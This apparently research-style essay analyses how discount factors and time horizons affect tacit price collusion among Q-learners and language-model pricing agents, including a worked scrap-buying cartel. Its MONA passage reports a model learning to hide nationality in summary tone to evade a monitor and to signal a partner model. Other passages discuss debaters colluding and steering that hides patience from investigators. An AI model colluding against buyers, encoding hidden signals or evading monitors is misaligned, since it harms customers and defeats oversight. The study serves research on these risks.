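No simulation appears to have paired two Q-learners with different discount factors. Studies of unequal learners have varied other traits, such as cost. Calvano and colleagues found that the profit gain fell only from 85% to 71% when one seller's cost was a quarter of the other's, and that the high-cost seller got a disproportionate share of the gain. *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) also studies how sellers with unequal costs divide their profits, and gives both a discount factor of 0.95.

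Anyone who runs the missing simulation will have to separate the effect of patience from that of learning speed. If two programs have discount factors of 0.95 and 0.5 and the same learning rate, the impatient one revises its estimates ten times as fast. Cutting the impatient program's learning rate from 0.15 to 0.015 would remove that difference but would also slow its early learning.

The closest existing work pairs a learning algorithm with a seller that follows a fixed rule. Xu, in *Tacit Collusion by Pricing Algorithm with Rule-Based Rivals*, considers rivals that never charge more than the learner did in the previous round and never respond to a price rise with a cut. One such rule is myopic and sets whatever price would earn the most now if the learner kept its last price. Xu shows that a patient enough learner does best by settling at the price it would choose if it moved first and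 the rival replied. Both sellers end up charging at least as much as before the learner arrived, and the rule-follower gains more than the learner. A myopic seller can therefore benefit from high prices without ever giving up current profit.

### A patient language model against a myopic one

The one experiment that gave sellers different discount factors used language models. Keppo and colleagues had copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, set prices against each other. Every round, each agent received a prompt with its role, the number of sellers, the round number and an instruction to maximise discounted profit. The prompt also gave its unit cost of $1, its discount factor, its latest pricing plan, and a history of up to 100 rounds with its prices, sales and profits and its rival's prices. The prompt did not include the demand formula or when the game would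 end. The agent replied with a price, a reason and a plan for later rounds.

The market is the one that Calvano and colleagues used. If A stands for e^((2 − price)/0.25), the proportion of buyers who choose seller 1 is

A₁ / (A₁ + A₂ + 1)

where the 1 represents buyers who choose neither. The competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.92.

A run ended when the two prices had differed by no more than 5% of the lower price for 100 rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds. Each condition had ten runs, and every run of the three pairings below ended before the limit. Keppo and colleagues then repeated the pairings with GPT-5-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, using five runs each.

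| Discount factors | DeepSeek: average price | Compared with competitive price | Average rounds | GPT-5-mini: average price | Compared with competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.95 | $1.80 | +22% | 195 | $2.31 | +57% |
| 0.95 and 0 | $1.62 | +10% | 141 | $2.00 | +36% |
| 0 and 0 | $1.47 | about 0% | 159 | $1.05 | −29% |

The differences between the DeepSeek pairings are far larger than the variation between runs, so an instruction about the future in a prompt changes prices, and in the expected direction. No later study appears to have repeated the comparison.

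Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences in patience weaken collusion. But average patience also falls, as it did with the distressed cartel members. The average discount factor drops from 0.95 to 0.475, and the experiment doesn't include a pair in which both agents have a discount factor of 0.475. By the grim-trigger calculation, such a pair could sustain the monopoly price in this market.

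Pairing different kinds of agents can also lower prices when their discount factors are the same. Two patient agents priced only 7% above the competitive level when one of them could not see its rival's past prices. A patient language model and a Q-learner with the same discount factor priced 2% to 8% above that level, depending on whether the Q-learner kept learning. But a patient 32-billion-parameter model and a patient 14-billion-parameter model priced 21% above it, nearly as much as two identical agents.

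The experiment also varied the number of patient agents. The published percentages understate the markups of groups larger than two because Keppo and colleagues measure every group against the competitive price for two sellers. In their formula, the competitive price falls to about $1.37 with three sellers, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five, if nothing else changes. Compared with these prices, groups of three, four and five charged about 46%, 23% and 15% more, instead of the reported 36%, 11% and 3%. Prices in the groups of five never stabilized, although a discount factor of 0.95 is well above what five equal sellers need in theory to sustain collusion.

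### How much of the 10% is price leadership

For two sellers of identical goods to collude, their average discount factor must be at least 1/2 if they can divide sales freely, and each seller's must be at least 1/2 if they cannot. The patient and myopic agents' discount factors average 0.475, and the myopic agent's is zero. Both conditions therefore rule out collusion, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

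Whatever the pair's average discount factor, the myopic agent charges its best price for the current round, given what it expects its rival to charge. The average therefore hardly helps the pair collude, even though it exceeds the 0.40 that equal sellers need in this market, where the agents' products were not identical.

When products differ, however, the myopic agent's best price rises by about 44 cents for every dollar the patient agent adds to its price. A patient agent that understands this can raise its price, wait for the other to follow and earn more than under competition. This form of price leadership would fail with identical goods, because the follower would undercut the leader by a cent and take every customer.

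The leadership prices in the table are an original calculation from the demand formula and are not reported by Keppo and colleagues. The calculation finds the follower's best price for each price the leader might charge, then the leader's most profitable price given those responses. The observed prices come from a run that Keppo and colleagues present as representative.

| | Patient agent's price | Myopic agent's price | Average compared with competitive price | Patient agent's profit compared with competition | Myopic agent's profit compared with competition |
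|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | $1.47 | $1.47 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Price leadership | $1.64 | $1.54 | +8% | +6% | +32% |
| Observed run | $1.65 | $1.60 | +10% | +18% | +34% |

Leadership thus accounts for about 8 of the 10 percentage points. The rest comes from the myopic agent, which charged about five cents more than its best reply of $1.55. The patient agent's price is within two cents of the prediction. If the follower reacts one round late and the leader discounts at 0.95, the leader's best steady price drops slightly, to $1.63.

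That mistake cost it less than 1% of its profit, so it had little reason to change. It also had little time to do so, because the representative run ended after 103 rounds. In one of Keppo and colleagues' preliminary tests, an agent alone in the same market needed 224 rounds to settle near its best price. The stopping rule also adds a bias, because it ends a run only when the two sellers' prices are within 5% of each other. The leadership prices are 6% apart, so a pair that settled exactly there would never have met the rule.

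Only the leader gives up short-run profit, as a colluding seller would. The follower needs no threat, because it does what is best for it in every round. The leader could earn more in a single round by cutting its price to about $1.50, but it has no reason to if it expects the follower to reply with lower prices from then on. If a cut brought the competitive price back for good, a discount factor of about 0.53 would be enough to keep the leader at $1.64. One patient seller can therefore keep prices moderately above the competitive level on its own. A very accommodating leader with a discount factor of 0.95 would charge as much as $1.79 rather than return to competition, and the average price would then be about 15% above the competitive level. Any average price from zero to 15% above the competitive level is consistent with a myopic follower that replies optimally.

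The agents' written reasons are loosely consistent with leadership. The patient agent wrote that it was holding its price at $1.65 to avoid a price war with an opponent charging around $1.60, and the myopic agent planned to stay slightly below its rival if the rival raised its price. But if the myopic agent had stayed five cents below at every price, the patient agent would have done best by charging about $1.94. The patient agent seems not to have tested how far the myopic agent would follow.

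To measure how much of the effect is leadership, the experimenters could replace the myopic language model with a short program that calculates the best reply to its rival's last price. If the patient agent still settled near $1.64, leadership would be enough to explain the result, without a weakened cartel.

### Prices that fit no theory

GPT-5-mini reproduced the ranking of the three pairings, but its prices make little sense as profit maximisation. The two patient agents charged $2.31, well above the monopoly price. By the demand formula, this earned them only about 7% more than competition would have, compared with 51% more at the monopoly price. The two myopic agents charged $1.05, barely above cost, and earned about a tenth of the competitive profit.

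The mixed pair gave the oddest result, an average price of $2.00, which is far higher than leadership can explain. If both agents charged about that much, the myopic one could have cut its price to $1.69 and earned 31% more in the same round. An agent that passes up such a gain is not behaving myopically, even if it was prompted to. The GPT-5-mini runs therefore show that prompt wording about the future affects prices, but they are poor evidence of how a patient and an impatient seller interact.

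Other wording moved GPT-5-mini's prices even further. When Keppo and colleagues told the agents to avoid collusion, without saying how, all three pairings charged between $1.03 and $1.05.

Round numbers may explain part of this. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained small language models that ended up charging exactly twice their cost. They also tested six untrained models, one of them both with and without reasoning, in markets with all prices multiplied by ten. In theory this should make no difference, but in six of the seven cases it changed how close prices came to the monopoly level. GPT-5-mini's mixed pairs charged $2.00, which is also twice their unit cost of $1. Groups of three patient DeepSeek agents charged $2.00 too, although that is also the monopoly price for three sellers. Running the same experiment with a unit cost of, say, $1.37 would show whether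 the agents chose $2.00 for its profit or because it was a convenient number.

### Do language models retaliate?

Keppo and colleagues measured prices, not reactions to cheating. Tran and Yu test for retaliation by copying a running market, forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price for a round, and comparing its rival's next prices in the two versions. Even without collusion, a seller in this market that cares only about current profit lowers its price by 29 to 44 cents for each dollar its rival cuts, so only a larger response that makes the cut unprofitable counts as punishment. Q-learners easily meet this standard, cutting their price by 1.3 times as much as the cheater did.

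Of nine pricing agents that Tran and Yu prompted but did not train, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, while a version told to maximise only current profit did not. This is the best evidence so far that a prompt about the future can change how a language model responds to cheating. Yet GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. It wrote about price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, but some other agents also wrote about them and never retaliated.

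Tran and Yu's result casts doubt on earlier evidence of punishment. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer ran the best-known experiment with language models as sellers, which *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes as 21 runs of 300 rounds for each of two prompts. One sign of punishment in their data was that an agent's price rose and fell with its rival's previous price. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, after telling it to ignore the future. One would expect the prices of any two sellers who respond to each other to move together, so the pattern does not show that the sellers formed a cartel.

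Tran and Yu also varied the discount factor during training. Much as in Q-learning, it determines how much credit a price gets for the profits that follow it. They trained copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, against three kinds of rival.

| Rival during training | Trained with a discount factor of 0.9 | Trained with a discount factor of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the same model | Charges about the competitive price | Charges about the competitive price |
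| A program that copies the agent's last price | Keeps to about the monopoly price | Undercuts to the competitive price |
| A program that keeps cheating unless a price war stops it | Matches price cuts | Charges about the competitive price |

Patience mattered only when the rival's later prices depended on what the agent did. It made no difference when the rival was a copy of the agent, because a copy never cheated systematically and never tied its price to the agent's. So training an agent to value the future may not make it more collusive, because the outcome depends on which rival it trains against.

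Two trained agents can also charge the same price but respond differently to price cuts. An agent trained against the copying program learned to avoid provoking a reaction, but not to react itself. When Tran and Yu paired it with a copy of itself, both charged twice their cost, and either could have profited from a 10% cut. Pairs trained against the cheating program charged the same high price, but in four of nine training runs each agent matched the other's cuts, so a 10% cut lost money. Even in these pairs, a cut of up to 5% would have been profitable. Without help, none of the models learned to fight the price war that would have stopped the cheating program, because they almost never tried one.

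Agents that have learned to expect punishment for cutting prices, but not to punish others' cuts, act like patient sellers. Their high price would last only until one of them tried a lower price and went unpunished. An impatient agent would probably try one sooner, but no experiment has tested this by pairing trained agents with different discount factors.

### Comparisons that remain open

Keppo and colleagues used only the two extreme discount factors, 0.95 and 0. Theories of unequal patience make different predictions for intermediate discount factors, but these would be hard to tell apart in this market. The demand formula implies that sellers with discount factors of 0.95 and 0.3 could sustain a common price of up to about $1.84. If they could agree on different prices, the patient seller could charge $1.92 and the impatient one $1.88. The two predictions differ by only about six cents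 on average, barely more than the myopic agent's five-cent error.

Nearly identical products would make a sharper test, because prices would then fall almost to cost if a group failed the condition. The agents would also need a way to divide sales. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, they could not talk, propose market shares or pay each other. The patient agent could favour the impatient one only by charging a higher price than its rival, and had to work this out without knowing the demand formula. An experiment in which agents proposed shares before each round, as firms do in Andersson's and Ortner's models, would show whether a patient agent offers an impatient one a large enough share to keep it colluding.

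No agent in these experiments had a known last round. Negotiating agents let deadlines pass when they could not see a clock, so putting an end date in an agent's prompt may not be enough to make it act on that date. An experiment could give one agent 50 rounds and its rivals 200, tell all of them, and compare prices in rounds 40 to 50 with prices in the same rounds for a group in which no agent leaves.

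## AI agents in use: where their time horizons come from and what follows for collusion

In the pricing experiments, researchers wrote a discount factor into each agent's prompt. An AI agent that buys or sells for a firm may have no such number in its instructions. Its time horizon then depends on the targets and deadlines that its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) gives it, how long its sessions last, what it remembers between them, habits the model acquired in training, and whether a newer model will soon replace it.

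### Instructions and deadlines

The evidence is strongest for instructions as a source of agents' time horizons. Keppo and colleagues raised and lowered prices by changing the discount factor in a prompt, and Liang and Xu shifted bargaining results in the same way. Vaguer instructions work less well. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented and then had them choose between small sums at different dates, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. They converted the answers into discount factors, which could range from 0.62 to 0.95. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, moved across nearly the whole range. GPT-4o discounted the future more when told to be future-oriented.

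An end date in the prompt affects a model's choices as intended only if the model can reason about it. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its answer depended mostly on the order of the options. Only the strongest commercial models, including Claude, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models seemed to rely on a crude rule that failed at longer deadlines. An end date may therefore have little effect when a firm runs a cheap model.

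### Patience acquired in training

If a prompt doesn't mention the future, the weight a model gives to future profit may depend on habits from its training. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, developers set a discount factor, but mostly for computational convenience, according to *Why wait?* (2026). That factor applies to the steps of a training task, so it need not match how the model weighs this month's profit against next month's.

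Researchers measure this second kind of patience by offering models money at different dates. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), models chose between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later sum that a model valued as highly as $1,000 now. If that sum was $1,250 after a year, for example, a dollar in a year was worth 80 cents to the model. GPT-4o's values followed a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out. On this curve, a dollar after a delay of d is worth 1/(1 + kd), where a higher k means less patience. The curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones, although the researchers left out models whose answers were too inconsistent.

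If an agent discounts hyperbolically, the sum of its monthly discount factors, 1 + 1/(1 + k) + 1/(1 + 2k) + …, grows without limit. Any constant share of a cartel's profit, however small, would then eventually be worth more to the agent than one month of the whole market, so its share floor would be zero. This holds only if the agent expects the cartel to last forever, and the measurements stop at five years. But it shows that a model can discount the next month steeply and still be easy to keep in a cartel.

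Studies disagree on whether language models are more or less patient than people. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023), GPT-3.5 chose by date and used the amounts only when the dates were the same. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), every model tested discounted more steeply than people. In 2026, Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that the models' discount rate, k, was between an eighth and a third of that of a human comparison group. Their questionnaire measures k per day, so $100 a month away was worth about $89 to $95 to the models and $72 to the people.

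The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, gave open models a job-search problem. Each day, the agent receives unemployment benefit and a job offer, which it can accept permanently or turn down in the hope of a better one. A patient agent holds out for a higher wage, so the lowest wage a model accepts reveals its discount factor. Average daily discount factors ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. Even at 0.8, a dollar received in a month would be worth about a tenth of a cent today. The low numbers probably reflect the models' failure to work out the value of waiting, as well as any impatience.

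Wording also mattered a great deal. When Cook and colleagues described the problem as a job search instead of an asset sale, Mistral Small 3.1's discount factor rose by 0.46 and OLMo 2's fell by 0.52. Giving the model a persona made almost no difference. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models did not become steadily more willing to wait as the reward for waiting grew. A principal who does not specify patience in the prompt therefore cannot predict its agent's discount factor, particularly since most of these studies used older models than firms now run.

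Access to a model's internals offers more control through steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it answers. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used steering to multiply the relative odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, and *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* reports large shifts in both directions for a 32-billion-parameter model. Cook and colleagues could adjust the patience of Phi 4 but not of Gemma 3. Where steering works, a developer could make a pricing agent more patient without leaving any sign in the prompt, where an antitrust investigator would probably look first.

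### Sessions, memory and replacement

The effect of session length and memory on collusion is mostly conjecture. An agent that keeps nothing between sessions cannot recognise a rival that cheated last week unless someone gives it the records, so without them it could not punish the rival, however patient it was. An agent that expects its session to end soon can punish but has little to lose from being punished. No published experiment appears to separate these two effects.

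In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played 15 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma without being told how many there would be. They cooperated 89% to 95% of the time through the last round. So a session's end date may do little to weaken collusion if only the principal knows it.

The same should hold for replacement by a newer model. If an agent has a 1 in 26 chance of being replaced each week and puts no value on its successor's profits, its weekly discount factor falls only to 0.96, which means a share floor of 4%. A known replacement date is far more disruptive, because in the last week the agent has no future profits to lose.

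It is uncertain whether models care about their successors at all. *Utility Engineering* asked models to rate futures in which their own preferences had reversed. Larger models objected more strongly to such changes, particularly changes to their deepest preferences. This suggests that they might prefer a successor with similar values, but not that they would give up market profit to help one.

### Known last rounds

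Models behave very differently when the end date is known. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) had 25 models play cooperation games, mostly ten rounds long, and stated the number of rounds in the prompt. Backward induction predicts defection in every round, but people typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round, stayed above 54% through round 9, and never cooperated in round 10. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost always at first and 57% of the time in the last round. That drop may have had nothing to do with the approaching end. The frontier models played against fixed strategies, some of which always defect, and Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 5% after its opponent defected. If about 60% of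 its opponents cooperated in round 9, those rates alone would produce the 57%. These models played each pairing only once, so the figures are rough.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that Qwen 2.5 models of any size did not cut their contributions to a public goods game in a round that the prompt identified as the last. In this game, played in groups of four, each player earns most by keeping its tokens, but all do better if everyone contributes. The models contributed more when the prompt described an open-ended game than when it described a fixed number of rounds, so they reacted to the type of game but not to their position in it.

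Gemini 3 Pro defected when it had nothing left to lose but did not reason back from there to defect earlier. If an agent in a cartel behaved this way, a known end date would break the agreement only in the agent's last round. The other members could avoid even that by giving the agent the whole profit in that round, as with the closing quarry.

### Training agents to be short-sighted

Developers may also make agents short-sighted on purpose. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a method for this called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward and a score from an overseer, who estimates how useful the action will be later without seeing what happens. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained on this objective has no incentive to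 influence any later state or reward. The agent can still learn actions that are useful later, but only those the overseer expects to be useful.

They aimed to stop models from scoring well through multi-step plans that their designers would not want. In one test, Gemini 1.5 Flash summarised a loan application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality, but the researchers had built the data so that using nationality gave better scores. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively.

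The two steps resemble two cartel members helping each other without the overseer noticing. Farquhar and colleagues then had a separate, frozen model finish the task, and scored the summary by the quality of that model's decision instead of by the overseer's estimate. The agent soon learned to pass nationality to the frozen model through the tone of the summary. So short-sighted training did not prevent cooperation with a later partner once the agent's score depended on that partner's performance.

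A pricing agent trained with MONA would in effect have its overseer's horizon. Keeping the gravel price at €20 gives up about €50,000 this month, but the agent will still do it if the overseer scores a calm market as worth more than that. MONA should prevent an agent from discovering a collusive scheme that its overseer doesn't understand, but not from following one that its overseer likes. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that MONA removes only the incentives that come from reinforcement learning, so habits from other training can remain. They don't recommend it for today's systems, because it can reduce performance.

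In the simplest model, myopic agents don't collude because each would undercut its rivals at any share short of the whole market. In other settings, a myopic seller can follow a patient price leader, and poorly informed myopic learners can get stuck at high prices.

A more speculative objection is that if both quarries run the same model, each agent might conclude that the other will do whatever it does. If both cut their price to €19.90, each earns €49,995 instead of €50,000, so both would hold the price without valuing the future at all. This is called superrational reasoning. *Open Problems with Myopia* applies it to successive agents that can each accept a small loss to benefit their successors. An agent that does so can be confident that its predecessors did too, so it comes out ahead.

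That argument is weaker in a market, where an agent can already see from the price history what its predecessors did, so its own choice this month gives it no new evidence about them. The argument for two copies acting at the same time doesn't have this problem, but the myopic agents that Keppo and colleagues tested were copies of one model and still competed.

*Non-myopia stories* lists other ways a supposedly short-sighted model could act with the future in mind, such as imitating far-sighted people or trading with other models. It also discusses AI safety via debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. If the same systems debate repeatedly, each could agree not to expose the other's mistakes. A debater that cares only about the current debate would have no reason to keep such an agreement, which is one reason to train debaters to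 be short-sighted. *Non-myopia stories* argues that these things could happen but reports no experiments.

### Three agents buying scrap

The theory can also apply to agents that collude against people. Suppose three dealers use AI agents to buy scrap metal from independent collectors. The collectors bring in 1,000 tonnes a week, and any one dealer could take all of it and resell it at €300 a tonne. If the agents hold the buying price at €200, the dealers gain €100,000 a week between them. An agent that offers a few cents more gets all the scrap for one week, after which the agents bid the price up to €300 and the dealers gain nothing.

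The agents differ only in their horizons:

- The standing agent has no end date and a weekly discount factor of 0.95.
- The quarterly agent has a profit target for the current 13 weeks, and then gets a new one.
- The pilot agent is part of a trial that ends after week 20.

The quarterly and pilot agents value every week equally until their date and put no value on anything after it.

The standing agent needs future gains worth at least €100,000 to it, which a constant share of 5% would provide. The quarterly agent needs the whole €100,000 in week 13, in week 26 and at the end of every later quarter, because no later price war can hurt its results against the current target. The pilot agent needs the whole €100,000 in week 20. In other weeks, both would keep colluding for no payment, since the coming payment is worth as much as they could take by outbidding the others. Over the first 26 weeks,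 the quarterly agent gets a minimum of €200,000 and the pilot agent €100,000, which leaves €2.3 million for the standing agent.

A more even agreement might split the gain equally in all other weeks:

| Weeks | Standing agent, per week | Quarterly agent, per week | Pilot agent, per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 | €33,333 | €33,333 | €33,333 |
| 13 | €0 | €100,000 | €0 |
| 14 to 19 | €33,333 | €33,333 | €33,333 |
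| 20 | €0 | €0 | €100,000 |
| 21 to 25 | €50,000 | €50,000 | gone |
| 26 | €0 | €100,000 | gone |

The end dates must differ. If the pilot ended in week 26, two agents would each need the whole €100,000 that week. The agreement would fail then and, by backward induction, in every earlier week. The standing agent could prevent this by paying one of them €100,000 in cash. This would be worthwhile because, in week 26, its later gains would be worth about €900,000 to it.

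The agents might also want to shut out a fourth dealer, run by a person. Suppose she would otherwise join them and take a quarter of the gain, but would give up for good if the agents paid €300 a tonne for four weeks. Ignoring the final weeks, each agent would lose €25,000 a week for four weeks compared with letting her in, and then gain €8,333 a week. Without discounting, it would need 16 weeks in total to break even. The quarterly agent never has that long, and would lose €25,000 even if they started in the first week of a quarter. Starting in week 1, the pilot agent would gain about €33,000 and the standing agent about €43,000. Those two could compensate the quarterly agent, but without compensation it would rather let her in.

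### Offers from outside

The collectors lose €100,000 a week, so they might pay one agent to break the agreement. It would take the payment, outbid the others for a week and give up its later gains. Under the more even agreement, the offer has to exceed these amounts:

| Week of the offer | Standing agent | Quarterly agent | Pilot agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €627,000 | €400,000 | €600,000 |
| 7 | €649,000 | €200,000 | €400,000 |
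| 12 | €673,000 | €33,000 | €233,000 |
| 13 | €678,000 | €0 | €200,000 |
| 14 | €719,000 | €450,000 | €200,000 |
| 20 | €774,000 | €250,000 | €0 |

The quarterly agent is the easiest to draw away from the collusion up to week 13, followed by the pilot agent from week 14 to week 20. Each agent would leave for almost any payment in its last week.

The collectors should still make their offer early. Each week they wait reduces the quarterly agent's price by €33,000 but costs them €100,000, so paying just over €400,000 in week 1 is cheaper. The other agents could respond by paying the quarterly agent more to stay, but the collectors would get back everything the agents had been taking. If the collectors discount the future as the standing agent does, ending the cartel in week 1 is worth €1.9 million to them, so they could raise their offer far above €400,000.

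The collectors would struggle to use this advantage. There are many of them, and each would prefer the others to pay. A payment would work only if it counted towards the agent's target, and the agents might start colluding again next quarter. The collectors would also need to know the agents' targets and end dates, which gives dealers a reason to keep these secret. No experiment appears to have tested outside offers to colluding AI agents, so this is all theoretical.

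### What could hold such a group together

The quarterly agent's dealer will still be in business next quarter, and its owner cares about profit then. The owner could include this in the agent's objective. If the agent received a credit of €66,667 for handing over a working agreement, it would accept an ordinary third of the gain in week 13. Prompts have changed agents' patience in experiments, so such an instruction could work, but there is no evidence that principals give one. A lasting principal does not guarantee a patient agent, just as long-lived shareholders do not guarantee a patient manager. An owner who wrote this credit into a prompt would also create written evidence of the cartel.

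A successor could inherit the agreement if it received the price records and the same instructions, but it might not cooperate to the same degree. Affonso found that cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 6% with GPT-5 Mini, and rose from 8% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% with Gemini 3 Flash. The four frontier Claude models were closer together, at 69% to 72%. A dealer that upgrades its agent may therefore break an agreement unintentionally, or start cooperating with rivals it used to compete with. These were abstract games, however, and a prompt with a clear profit target might reduce the differences.

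Principals could also give their agents the same horizon, deliberately or by buying the same software. Keppo and colleagues suggest that merger reviews should consider whether a merger would give pricing agents more similar objectives, including discount rates. Similar horizons help a cartel only if they are long. Three standing agents with a discount factor of 0.95 would each need just 5% of the gain, while three agents in pilots ending on the same day could not collude. How often firms use the same horizon is unknown.

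Binding contracts would make horizons matter much less. If the quarterly agent could commit in week 1 to accepting a third of the gain in week 13, the others would not have to give it everything that week. Courts will not enforce such a promise, but software might. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda on conflict between powerful AIs suggests that these AIs might hand tasks to subagents bound by instructions that others can check, and promise to cooperate only with those that have made the same commitment. It also warns that two AIs could lock in incompatible demands, for example if each binds a successor. In the scrap market, the quarterly and pilot agents might both commit to taking half the gain while the standing agent commits to taking a third. The agenda presents these commitments as a possibility, and they would do little if a principal could rewrite its agent's instructions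 overnight.
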